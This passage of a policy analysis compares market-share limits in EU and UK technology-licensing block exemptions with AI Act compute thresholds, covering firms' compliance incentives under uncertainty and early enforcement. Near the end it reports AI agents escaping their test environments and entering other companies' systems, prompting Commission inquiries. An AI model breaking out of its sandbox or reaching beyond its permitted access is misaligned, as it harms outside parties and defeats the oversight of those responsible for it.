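If the market is all plant-based drinks, the oat-drink company only has to show that its rivals sell at least EUR 28 million between them. A trade association's estimate of "about 50 million" would be enough. A company at 29% needs far better data, and it can pass the limit even if its own sales don't grow. For example, a company that sells EUR 12 million has 28.6% of the market when its rivals sell EUR 30 million, but 31.6% if one of them closes a factory and rivals' sales fall to EUR 26 million.

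The regulation reduces the difficulty in two ways. Companies calculate their shares from the previous calendar year, so they do not have to forecast them. If they cannot get data on sales by value, they may estimate their shares from other reliable information, such as the number of units sold.

### How the buyer's limit changed between 2009 and 2010

Under the 1999 vertical regulation, the safe harbour usually depended on the supplier's market share. It depended on the buyer's share instead if the supplier had agreed to sell to only one buyer in the EU. The Commission later became more concerned about powerful retailers, and in July 2009 it published a draft under which the safe harbour would apply only if neither party had more than 30% of any relevant market affected by the agreement, including the markets where the buyer resold the goods.

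Suppliers objected that they could not apply such a test, because shops often compete within a single town. The chain in the example has 15% of national purchases, but it might have 60% of running-shoe sales in a town where it owns the only sports shop. The shoe manufacturer would have had to define a local market for each shop, estimate what every competing shop sold there, and do the same for all its other retailers. A supplier with 300 small dealers might have needed hundreds of local market shares, and it could have lost the exemption for its agreement with a dealer that had the only shop in a remote valley.

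The text the Commission adopted in 2010 measured the buyer's share on the market where it purchases the goods, and the 2022 regulation kept this rule. Retailers usually buy on national or wider markets, so the supplier needs one figure for each buyer instead of one for each town. For most small dealers, the supplier needs no calculation, because a shop with a few employees clearly buys less than 30% of a country's running shoes.

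The Commission kept the limit at 30% but changed what companies had to measure. It accepted a less accurate measure of power over consumers, since a chain with no competitors in a town can still have a small share of national purchases. If such an agreement turns out to do harm, the Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so the companies keep their protection for the period in which they relied on the rule.

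### Technology licences and the sales of other licensees

Technology licences have their own block exemption, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026). It covers agreements in which one company lets another use patents, secret know-how, software copyright or similar rights to produce goods or services. It replaced a 2014 regulation on 1 May 2026 and runs until 30 April 2038. It does not cover contracts mainly for reselling software, or pools in which several owners license their patents together.

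The limit depends on whether the two companies compete. Competitors may have a combined share of no more than 20%, while companies that do not compete may each have up to 30%. A licensor and a licensee with 12% each have a combined share of 24%, so they would be exempt only if they did not compete. A company can count as a competitor before it has sold anything, if it would realistically enter the product market soon without the licence.

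These limits apply in two kinds of market. The product market consists of the products made with the licensed technology and their substitutes. The technology market consists of the licensed technology and others that licensees could use instead. A licensor that manufactures nothing has no share of the product market but may have a large share of the technology market.

A natural way to measure that share would be to compare what each technology earns in royalties. This is difficult in practice, so the regulation measures how widely products use the technology, a method known as the "footprint". The CMA's *Assimilated Transfer Technology Block Exemption Review* (2025), a consultation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes how it works under the 2014 rules, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The share of the technology market is

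(the licensor's sales + all its licensees' sales of products using the technology) / all sales of competing products.

The bottom figure includes products made with technologies that their owners use themselves and do not license to anyone.

Suppose an engineering firm invents a coating that stops ski goggles from fogging up. It makes no goggles and licenses the coating to three manufacturers, none of which has a competing technology. Total sales of ski goggles stay at EUR 200 million a year, and all goggles compete with each other. The licensees' sales of goggles with the coating, in millions of euros, are:

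| Year of sales | Licensee A | Licensee B | Licensee C | Combined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 2027 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 2028 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 66 | 33% |

The engineering firm has never sold goggles, but its share of the technology market has passed 30%, which puts its agreements with all three licensees over the limit. Licensee A has only 9% of goggle sales and grew slowly in 2028. Its agreement is over the limit mainly because licensee C tripled its sales.

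The engineering firm may know its licensees' sales from their royalty reports, but it may not know them if the licensees pay a fixed annual fee. It also has to estimate what the other goggle manufacturers sold. If it knows that its licensees sold EUR 66 million but can only say that the whole market was between EUR 190 million and EUR 240 million, its share could be from 27.5% to 34.7%.

Licensee A knows even less, because it sees only its own sales. The engineering firm has good reason not to show A the royalty reports of B and C, which are A's competitors. The firm could safely tell A the overall share, but the regulation does not require it to. A licensee that cares about the exemption should ask for this figure in the contract.

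### Technologies without sales

A technology that has not yet led to any sales has a market share of zero, according to a recital to the regulation. The engineering firm's share was therefore zero when it signed its first licence in early 2026, even if no other coating worked nearly as well.

This is not a realistic measure of market power, since a patent on the only treatment for a disease gives its owner great power before the first dose is on sale. But the parties can usually tell whether any product using the technology has reached the market, without information about rivals. The alternative would be to guess how a new technology will compare with others that may also be unfinished.

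The difficulty returns when sales begin, because a technology that creates a new kind of product with no substitutes can go from zero to 100% market share with the first sale. A limit based on the previous year's sales would then protect the agreement only briefly, and the protection might end before the licensee had recovered the cost of its factory.

### Three years of grace

The 2026 regulation extended the grace period from two years to three. The exemption continues for three calendar years after the year in which the share first passed the limit.

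In the goggles example, the parties calculate their share for 2029 from sales in 2028, so the share first exceeds 30% in 2029. The three existing agreements stay exempt until the end of 2032, a year longer than under the old rule. Someone could argue that the share passed the limit in 2028, when the sales took place, and that the exemption therefore ends at the end of 2031. A cautious licensor would plan for the earlier date.

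The grace period covers only agreements that were within the limit when they began. If a fourth manufacturer takes a licence in 2030, when the share is still 33%, its agreement is not exempt when it begins. Licensee A's contract, with the same terms, would stay exempt for almost three more years.

The companies may also use an average of the last three years if the previous year is "not representative" of their position. Their combined sales of EUR 116 million from 2026 to 2028 are 19.3% of the EUR 600 million of goggles sold in those years. The engineering firm would have a good argument for using the average if C's sales tripled because of a single large order, but a weak one if C had become more popular, since 2028 would then be a fair guide to its position. The average can help a company with unusual sales, but the regulation doesn't define "representative", so the company may not know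 whether it qualifies.

The regulation gives less protection to companies that become competitors. If licensee B later develops its own coating and licenses it to others, the list of hardcore restrictions for non-competitors normally continues to apply to its agreement with the engineering firm. The market-share limit has no similar exception, so under the regulation's wording the two companies would apparently have to meet the combined limit of 20%.

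### What happens above the limit

According to the recitals of the European Commission's regulation, exceeding the market-share limit creates no presumption that an agreement restricts competition or, if it does, that it fails the conditions of Article 101(3). Exclusive licences between companies that do not compete often fall outside the prohibition. But companies above the limit cannot presume that an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm either, so they have to assess each agreement individually.

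The parties to an agreement lose the exemption only on the market where they exceed the market-share limit. If manufacturers also used the anti-fog coating in diving masks, where its share was 10%, the agreement would remain exempt for diving masks.

Some technologies almost always exceed the market-share limit. If every mobile phone must use a particular patent to connect to a network, the patent owner's share is close to 100%, however few phones it sells itself. The European Commission acknowledges that licences for such "standard essential" patents usually fall outside the block exemption.

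The guidelines to the 2014 regulation offered a second, less formal safe harbour for agreements above the market-share limits. Under the guidelines, an infringement was unlikely if the agreement contained no hardcore restrictions and at least four other independently controlled technologies could replace the licensed one at a comparable cost to the user. This "4+ test" did not require calculating market shares.

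### What companies told the Commission in 2024

The European Commission spent about two years evaluating the 2014 regulation before it wrote the 2026 one. It held a public consultation and a workshop, sent questions to national competition authorities, and commissioned a study that included interviews with companies and experts. Of the 20 responses to the consultation, nine came from business associations, five from companies, two from associations of lawyers, two from citizens, and one each from a public authority and a non-governmental organisation.

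Of the 16 that gave an opinion on the whole regulation, 11 thought it provided legal certainty, four disagreed and one did not know. Fewer answered the more specific questions:

| Legal certainty provided | Market-share limits | 4+ test |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 8 | 4 |
| Slightly low | 1 | 5 |
| Very low | 3 | 2 |

The question about shares covered both product and technology markets, so the exact number of respondents who found the technology limit hard to apply is unknown. But the four who considered legal certainty low mainly criticised that limit. One business organisation reported that companies in practice check only the product market, although the test covers both.

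Respondents, interviewees and workshop participants gave several reasons why the technology limit was difficult:

- The technology may be so new that nobody can say what it competes with.
- Companies lack data on other technologies and the terms on which their owners license them.
- Two patents may be substitutes in one product and complementary in another, or become substitutes only if the price changes.
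- A product can take up to ten years to develop, so it is unclear which period the companies should examine.
- When they sign the licence, the parties may not know what kind of product the technology will end up in.
- Large companies own so many patents that they may be unsure whether they compete with each other, and therefore whether the limit is 20% or 30%.

Better sales data would solve only some of these problems. If the parties do not know what product the licensee will make, they cannot tell which product market's sales to use in the footprint method.

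The 4+ test was supposed to help companies that could not calculate a market share, but seven of the 11 respondents who rated it considered its legal certainty low. Companies often did not know of four substitutes, or there were fewer than four. They also found it hard to tell whether other technologies were available at a comparable cost, since licence terms are usually confidential.

These numbers are too small to measure how common the problems are, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the interviews and the workshop produced similar criticisms, and there was little enforcement evidence to check them against. Only three national authorities mentioned any cases related to the regulation, and two of those cases had ended without a decision. Companies may therefore have applied the technology limit wrongly for years without anyone noticing.

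In *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of the EU competition rules*, the announcement that accompanied the review, the Commission named the technology limit as one of the areas where it could improve legal certainty. It considered removing the limit or replacing it with a count of rival technologies, but kept it and added the longer grace period, the three-year average and the explicit statement about zero shares. It also reworded the footprint method to cover both parties, because the 2014 text mentioned only the licensor. These changes make the limit more lenient, but a company still has to define the market and estimate its rivals' sales.

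### The UK's count of rival technologies

The UK had to replace its copy of the 2014 regulation by the same date. In March 2025, the CMA proposed keeping the share limits for product markets but dropping them for technology markets. There, an agreement would instead have qualified for the safe harbour only if at least three independent technologies could replace the licensed one. The CMA pointed out that the footprint method was only a proxy for a technology's strength, and expected companies to find it easier to count rival technologies.

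It chose three because it feared that a lower number would exempt harmful agreements, while the four in the EU guidelines could deny the exemption to beneficial ones, at least where the market was national. The parties' own technologies do not count towards the three, so an agreement between owners of competing technologies would need five technologies in total, and other agreements would need four.

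Five of the 12 consultation responses discussed the limits. Two supported the change. A business opposed it, arguing that counting three alternatives was even cruder than calculating a market share, and that a market with fewer than three could be highly competitive. Another respondent asked how anyone could find three competitors for a completely new technology.

In its final recommendation, *Assimilated Technology Transfer Block Exemption Review* (2025), the CMA accepted the last objection, that a new technology might have no substitutes and so fail the count. The same technology would pass the share limit because its share would be zero. The CMA therefore recommended keeping the share limit and adding the count as an alternative, so that an agreement would need to pass only one of the two tests.

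An academic's submission, *Response to proposed changes as part of assimilation of TTBER*, had also argued for using both kinds of information. A technology that nobody uses still exists, because a patent document describes how it works. But most patents are never used, and an unused technology may be expensive to adopt or require rare skills. It also tends to become obsolete as manufacturers improve the technologies they do use. The submission recommended counting only "real and concrete" alternatives, a phrase from EU cases about medicines.

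*The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, which has applied since 1 May 2026, adopted the CMA's final recommendation on both points. A rival technology counts only if a third party owns or controls it and licensees could realistically use it instead, given its characteristics, royalties, intended use and "commercial strength". To judge commercial strength, companies have to consider whether the rival technology is viable and whether it puts competitive pressure on the licensed one. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) received only four responses to its consultation on the draft. One suggestion was that the count should not apply to certain technologies, but the department made no substantive changes.

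| | EU regulation | UK order |
|---|---|---|
| Product market | 20% combined for competitors, 30% each for others | The same |
| Technology market | The same limits | The same limits, or at least three independent rival technologies |
| Grace period | Three calendar years | Three calendar years |
| Expiry | 30 April 2038 | 31 December 2038 |

The order would help the engineering firm in the goggles example. None of the parties has more than 30% of goggle sales, so the agreements pass the product-market test. If three other companies offer good anti-fog coatings, the agreements remain exempt in the UK even if the firm's share of the technology market there is 33%. They would still be exempt at 50%, as long as the other coatings remained realistic alternatives. Licensee A could check this by looking at what coatings are available, without seeing its competitors' royalty reports.

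Counting rival technologies means a company doesn't need to know how much its rivals sell, but it must still decide which technologies are substitutes. Suppose one rival coating is popular, a second is used by a single small manufacturer, and a third exists only as a patent. The company can name three rivals, but only one or two may be commercially strong enough to count, and it might need to look at sales to judge that.

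The share limit and the competitor count are most useful together when they fail in different situations. The CMA had worried about a market in which the parties have tiny shares and face one or two very large rivals. Those parties would fail the count despite having little market power, but would easily pass the share limit. A company that cannot estimate its share can use the count if it has several obvious competitors. Only companies that are uncertain under both tests still have a problem, for example because their technology has few clear substitutes and its sales are growing quickly.

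The UK's grace period applies when an agreement that once passed one of the tests no longer passes either. It also covers an agreement that stops meeting the relevant condition "for any reason", which appears to include the parties becoming competitors and so moving from the 30% limit to the 20% limit. The CMA originally wanted to keep the period at two years. It changed its mind after the European Commission proposed three, because many companies license the same technology in both the UK and the EU, and different rules would add to their costs.

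In return for the extra flexibility, UK companies must be able to show their reasoning. The CMA can ask a company that claims the exemption for information about the agreement, and the company normally has ten working days to reply. If it fails to provide the information without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can cancel the exemption for that agreement. A licensor that relies on three rival technologies therefore has good reason to record which ones it counted and why.

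## How firms act when they cannot tell which side they are on

Misjudging its market share still leaves a company able to defend its agreement on the merits, but a company that misjudges whether it has crossed an AI threshold may already be breaking the law. A company that is unsure therefore has to weigh the cost of performing duties it may not owe against the risk of a fine.

### A simple decision rule

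Let q be the firm's estimate of the probability that it is above the line, p the chance that the authority detects a breach, F the fine and K the cost of compliance. A firm that cares only about money performs the duties if

q × p × F > K.

Suppose a firm has K = EUR 2 million and p = 0.3. If the fine is EUR 15 million, the firm complies when q is more than 2 / (0.3 × 15) ≈ 0.44. If the fine is EUR 300 million, which is 3% of a turnover of EUR 10 billion, it complies when q is more than about 0.022. A small company would therefore ignore a 40% chance that it owed the duties, while a very large one would comply even if the chance were 2.5%.

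If a firm above the line has only a 10% chance of being fined, a fine of EUR 15 million gives it an expected fine of at most EUR 1.5 million. That is less than the cost of compliance, so the firm would not comply even if better information about the threshold showed that it was above the line.

The rule leaves out several factors. Both fines are legal maximums, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. It can also order a firm it catches to comply, so the firm then pays K as well as F. In the example with the smaller fine, that lowers the critical value of q from 0.44 to 0.39. An order to take a product off the market could cost the firm more than either K or F. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year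 and thinks they could hurt companies more. Many companies also obey the law because they think they should, or because their customers insist on it.

### Why uncertainty can cause too much compliance or too little

The decision rule treats q as given, but a firm that has not yet trained its model can lower q by using less compute. Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed choices of this kind in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), contains a full derivation and includes the example of a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields.

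Suppose the railway runs x trains, which earn it B(x) and cause expected damage of H(x). A court will decide afterwards how many trains were reasonable, and if the railway ran more, it must pay for all the damage. Let R(x) be the chance of that. The railway's expected profit is

B(x) − R(x) × H(x).

The best number of trains for society is the one at which another train would earn exactly as much as the damage it would add. At that number, the railway's gain from running one more is

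(1 − R) × H′ − R′ × H,

where H′ is the damage that another train adds and R′ is the increase in the chance of liability.

The first term pushes the railway towards running too many trains, because it may never have to pay for the extra damage. The second pushes it towards running too few, because each extra train raises the chance that it must pay for all the damage, including what a reasonable railway would have caused anyway.

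Suppose the damage is EUR 100,000 at the best number of trains, another train would add EUR 1,000, and the railway has a 50% chance of being liable. If another train raises that chance by one percentage point, the railway's expected liability rises by about EUR 1,500, of which EUR 500 is for the damage that train does and EUR 1,000 is for the higher chance of paying for the damage from the other trains. This exceeds the EUR 1,000 of damage the extra train does, so the railway runs too few trains. If another train raises the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, expected liability rises by about EUR 700 and the railway runs too many.

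Wide uncertainty about where the legal standard lies tends to produce too little compliance, because a small change in a firm's conduct barely changes its chance of being held liable. Narrow uncertainty tends to make firms comply too much. This can happen even if the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, since the two kinds of error do not cancel out.

The penalty matters as much as the width of the uncertainty. If the railway had to pay only for damage beyond what the standard allowed, a slight breach would cost it almost nothing. The second effect would disappear, and the railway would always run too many trains. A common recommendation is to divide penalties by the chance of punishment, so a 50% chance would double the damages. Calfee and Craswell found that this works if the railway pays only for the excess damage. If it pays for all the damage, the right multiplier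 is lower and may be less than one. In the example with a cost of EUR 1,500, it is about two-thirds.

### From an uncertain standard to an uncertain fact

Craswell and Calfee wrote mainly about vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they noted that a clear standard has the same effect on incentives if the court may measure the company's conduct wrongly. In both cases, the company's incentives depend on how much a change in its conduct alters the chance of liability.

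Suppose a country adopts the EU's one-third rule for modifiers, but without a fallback value. A firm wants to use 4 × 10^23 FLOP to retrain a model, and every 10^22 FLOP of training is worth EUR 30,000 to it. If it exceeds the threshold, complying with the duties would cost EUR 800,000, while ignoring them would carry a one-in-ten chance of a EUR 10 million fine, or EUR 1 million on average. These figures are again illustrative.

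| What the firm knows about the line | Its cheapest choice | Chance that it is over |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Use 3 × 10^23 FLOP | None |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4 × 10^23 | Use 2 × 10^23 FLOP | None |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5 × 10^23 | Use 4 × 10^23 FLOP and ignore the duties | 70% |

The threshold averages 3 × 10^23 FLOP in all three cases. In the second case, each extra 10^22 FLOP is worth EUR 30,000 to the firm but raises the chance of exceeding the threshold by five percentage points, which adds EUR 50,000 in expected costs, so the firm stops. In the third, the same increase raises the chance by only two points and adds EUR 20,000 in expected costs, so the firm continues.

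If the average penalty doubled to EUR 2 million, the firm in the third case would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP and perform the duties, although there is a 30% chance that it would not owe them. A higher fine therefore prevents some breaches but also causes some unnecessary compliance. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk-averse companies tend to overcomply more. A small firm that a single fine could bankrupt might stop at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or perform the duties, even when taking the chance has a lower expected cost.

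The AI Act's duties all start at once at the threshold, which encourages caution. The Commission could soften this effect when it sets fines, because according to Mondaq the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Low fines for firms barely above the threshold would give them less reason to stay far below it, but also less reason to find out exactly where it is.

Uncertainty can make a company worse off even if it responds perfectly. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that both legal and factual uncertainty harm firms when authorities concentrate on the worst breaches. A firm that turns out to be far over the line is more likely to face enforcement, but one far under it gains nothing from the extra margin. In the paper of the same name, Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large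 companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. A modifier might likewise prefer the low fixed thresholds in the AI Office's April 2025 draft to a more generous threshold that it cannot calculate.

### Precautionary compliance

The simplest response to uncertainty is to perform the duties anyway. This is attractive if they take little time or money, or if the firm would have done most of the work for other reasons. A firm that modifies a model and already keeps good records may need only a few days to write a training summary. An upper-tier provider, however, might have to pay outside experts to run tests that the law did not require.

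The code of practice shows how hard it is to tell whether a firm is complying as a precaution. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not. Mistral seems the most likely to have signed as a precaution, since Mistral Large could be above or below 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI's estimate for another Mistral model is far enough above that threshold that Mistral had a reason to sign anyway.

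No one appears to have published data on how many AI companies comply merely as a precaution. A notification or training summary looks the same whether the company was certain that the obligation applied or only worried that it might.

### Staying visibly below the line

A developer can also plan a model that is clearly too small to trigger the duties. French employment law provides good evidence that companies stay small to avoid duties when they can see the number that triggers them. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and report detailed information about their staff to the labour ministry.

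*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies French firms from 1995 to 2007, when extra rules applied to firms with 50 or more employees. The number of firms bulged just below 50 employees and dropped sharply between 49 and 50. The United States, which did not have these rules, had no such bulge. The paper estimates that the rules cost the firms they covered the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

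The model predicts a cluster of firms below the line and a gap above it. A manager who would ideally employ 52 people stops at 49, because employing three more would not justify the cost of the duties. A manager who would ideally employ 200 accepts the duties. In one illustration with a 1% labour tax and a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage, the smallest firm that crosses the line has 60 employees. In the real data, the gap is sparsely populated rather than empty, partly because of errors in the employment figures.

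The losses extend beyond the firms that hold back. Garicano and colleagues put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages cannot easily fall to offset the burden, so unemployment rises instead. If wages could fall freely, the cost would be 1.3%. Both estimates depend on their model of the economy, whereas the bulge of firms below 50 employees can be seen by counting firms.

A similar calculation applies to AI developers deciding whether to train less to avoid the upper-tier duties. Suppose those duties cost a developer EUR 2 million and each 10^24 FLOP of training is worth EUR 500,000 to it. The developer would save money by cutting a run to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it had planned to use less than 1.4 × 10^25, but not if it had planned to use 3 × 10^25.

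Developers may be able to stay below a compute threshold without giving up much capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and that expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one can save 20 to 76%. With a 40% saving, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP needs 9 × 10^24. The Commission's later guidelines count the compute used to train inherited parameters, but any saving in total compute remains.

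The paper shows that developers could use these techniques to stay under a threshold, but it does not show that any developer has done so. The techniques also save money, so a developer might adopt them even without the AI Act.

There is no measurement like the French one for AI models. Epoch AI's list is short, and many of its estimates are rough. The estimates it inferred from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would spread a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, too widely for anyone to notice it. The Commission is better placed to look, since it can ask providers for their own figures. Because providers may act on their best estimates despite the 30% error margin, any cluster would probably appear in the reported figures and be less sharp in the true ones.

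Outside AI, Meta responded similarly to a usage threshold when it restricted business sellers on Facebook Marketplace, which then lost its designation under the Digital Markets Act.

### Leaving the market

A firm can avoid the question by not selling its model in the EU. It does so if its profit there would be smaller than both the cost of compliance and the expected fine.

Suppose the illustrative firm thinks there is a 20% chance that it is above the line. Complying would cost EUR 2 million, and the expected fine for not complying is 0.2 × 0.3 × EUR 15 million = EUR 0.9 million. If its European profit would be EUR 500,000, it stays out of Europe, although it probably owes no duties. It would return if it knew it was below the line. Firms with few European customers are the most likely to leave for this reason, so their departure may attract little attention.

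In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (1 July 2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons predicted that unclear duties would discourage companies from modifying models and delay AI products. It expected thousands of modified models in the EU. The firm was arguing for a longer transition, and it wrote before the Commission published the one-third rule, which exempts most modifiers. The article does not show what companies later did.

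Meta's exclusion of EU companies from its multimodal Llama 4 models is a case of partial withdrawal, but it does not establish that an unobservable trigger was the cause. Meta knows how much compute it used, and a developer may keep a product out of Europe because of data protection, copyright or cost. Attributing a withdrawal to an unknown number would require internal documents or evidence that a firm returned once it learned the number.

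### Avoiding knowledge

Normally a firm should be willing to pay for the missing number. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of being above the line, with K = EUR 2 million, p = 0.3 and F = EUR 15 million as before. Without the number, it would comply, at a cost of EUR 2 million. If it learned the number first, it would have to spend that money only half the time, so the information is worth EUR 1 million.

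The result can change if the law punishes informed firms more severely. Under the AI Act, that depends on e, the chance that the Commission would consider the firm's ignorance negligent. A firm that does not look and does not comply then expects to pay

q × p × e × F.

If e is 0.3, a firm that does not check which side of the threshold it is on expects to pay 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 15 ≈ EUR 0.68 million. A firm that checks and then obeys the law expects to pay more, at q × K, or EUR 1 million, plus the cost of checking.

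Ignoring the cost of looking, the two options are equal when

e = K / (p × F),

which is 0.44 here. With a fine of EUR 300 million it is 0.022, so ignorance would benefit a very large company only if it was almost sure that the Commission would excuse it. A small company with little to fear from a fine has more to gain by not asking.

A legislator can remove the advantage of not knowing by treating a deliberate failure to ask as negligence, or as equivalent to knowledge. US criminal law has a similar doctrine called wilful blindness. The Commission's fallback value also gives modifiers a reason to find out the true threshold, which is usually less strict.

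Evidence of deliberate ignorance is hard to find in any industry, because firms seldom write down a decision not to ask a question, and from outside they look like firms that never thought to ask. There appears to be no documented case of an AI company deliberately avoiding learning a compute or usage figure. The Commission could test for this by asking modifiers what they did to find the original figure and checking whether they kept any written requests.

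### How contracts can divide the risk

A firm that lacks the figure it needs to check a threshold often has a contract with the company that holds that figure. Companies seldom publish their negotiated terms, so outsiders cannot tell how common the following clauses are in AI contracts.

The most direct contract term is a promise to disclose compute. A developer could give each licensee its estimate to two significant figures, in confidence, along with the method and the likely error. If it considers that too revealing, it could state a minimum instead. A modifier that knows the original model used at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP knows it can use up to 10^24 FLOP without exceeding a third of the original compute. Since the Commission might not accept a minimum, an estimate accurate to within 30% is safer. The contract should also require the developer to tell licensees if it corrects its figure.

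When a duty depends on use, the developer needs information from its customers. It could require them to report each quarter how many EU businesses use the model through their products, and to give 60 days' notice before a first launch in the EU so that it has time to appoint a representative. An independent accountant could compare the customers' lists, remove duplicates and tell the developer only the total.

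A warranty lets the modifier claim its losses if the developer's information is wrong, for example if the developer warrants that its model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 10^24. But the warranty does not bind the Commission. The modifier would still be a provider and have to write its documentation, so it also needs a promise of technical help. Some legal systems restrict agreements to reimburse regulatory fines, and a warranty from a start-up with no money is worth little.

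Contracts can also replace a threshold that licensees cannot observe with one they can. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train could forbid licensees to train it further with more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the legal threshold of 3 × 10^23. Each licensee could then check its own records without knowing the original figure. A developer that runs fine-tuning on its own computers could enforce the limit automatically. However, some licensees would stop at 2 × 10^23 FLOP even though they could legally use more.

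If disclosure saves each of 40 licensees EUR 50,000 in precautionary compliance costs, the developer of a paid model can recover some of that EUR 2 million by charging more for the licence. Firms that use open models are the most likely to modify them, but they rarely have a contract that protects them, because free licences typically disclaim all warranties and there is nobody to negotiate with.

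Under the AI Act, a company that builds a system on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if the model's provider has breached its duties (Help Net Security). A complaint that the provider withheld its compute figure would probably fail, since the Act does not require the provider to share it. A complaint about a missing training summary would be stronger, and the summary might help the company estimate the compute.

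### Enforcement since August 2026

The values of p and F were guesses until the Commission began to use its powers, and they are still very uncertain. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available when these are not enough. A company unsure of its position could raise the question in such a dialogue. This would draw attention to the company, but would also make a later accusation of negligence harder to sustain.

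*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first formal requests for information went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It appeared on 26 August, so 24 August is the more plausible of the two dates reported for the requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the total on 1 September. Such requests come before any formal investigation and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

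Accounts differ on how many companies received each kind of request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received them about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Her figures fit the official total better than Mondaq's statement that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone.

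According to Mondaq, the companies asked about copyright had failed to publish training summaries and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. Staying silent therefore seems to make detection more likely, at least when anyone can see the breach on the company's website. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can also lead to a fine, with the same maximum as for breaching the duties.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A provider that never checked would find it hard to argue that its ignorance was reasonable, and is in a much worse position than one that documented its estimate but reached the wrong answer.

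The Commission also depends on what companies know about themselves. In early November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This ignorance concerns incidents rather than thresholds, and nothing suggests it was deliberate.

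On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this was still the position.

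We can learn little from these cases about p for a firm close to a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are not disputing whether the law covers their best models, and the other requests concerned a document that was visibly missing. To catch a modifier that wrongly believes it used less than a third of the original model's compute, the AI Office would have to discover the modification and then obtain two sets of training records. A new whistleblower tool may help, because engineers know figures that outsiders cannot see.

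Staffing limits how often the AI Office can do such work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and the Commission has proposed adding another 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Until the office grows, a small firm near a compute threshold probably faces a much lower chance of detection than the 30% in the example, unless it has also failed to publish something anyone can look for.

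## What AI rules can and cannot take from competition law

A company that loses a safe harbour has to assess its agreement individually, whereas a company that crosses an AI threshold has new duties and risks a fine if it does not perform them. A measurement error that would be harmless in competition law can therefore put a company in breach of the AI Act.

Suppose 100 licensors each estimate their market share at 28% when it is really 32%. All of them wrongly believe that a block exemption protects their agreements. If five of the agreements restrict competition without enough benefit to justify it, only those five licensors have broken the law. Now suppose 100 AI developers each estimate their model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it is really 1.1 × 10^25. On the wording of Article 51, the presumption has applied to all 100 models, so every developer has failed to make the required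 notification, even if its model is harmless. Careful estimates would probably protect the developers from fines for negligence, but not from the duties.

A licensor and a developer face similar consequences if they wrongly think they are over a limit. The licensor pays for legal advice or drops a useful clause, and the developer pays for evaluations it did not have to run, but neither breaks the law.

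### Presumptions that a provider can rebut

Because the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, the final result for an AI provider can also depend on an individual assessment. A provider whose model is clearly behind the frontier can leave the upper tier, much as a company with 35% of a market can show that its agreement does more good than harm.

The company with 35% has no extra duties while it studies its agreement, but the provider must meet the upper-tier duties until the Commission accepts its arguments. The provider has to send those arguments with its notification, so a provider that does not know it has crossed the threshold never sends them.

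A legislature could bring AI rules closer to competition law by letting a successful rebuttal cancel the duties retroactively. A provider that was never near the frontier would then have owed only the notification. But some providers would skip the duties in the hope of winning later, as companies can with agreements above the market-share limit. Skipping a duty is more dangerous if the duty is to test a model before the public can use it.

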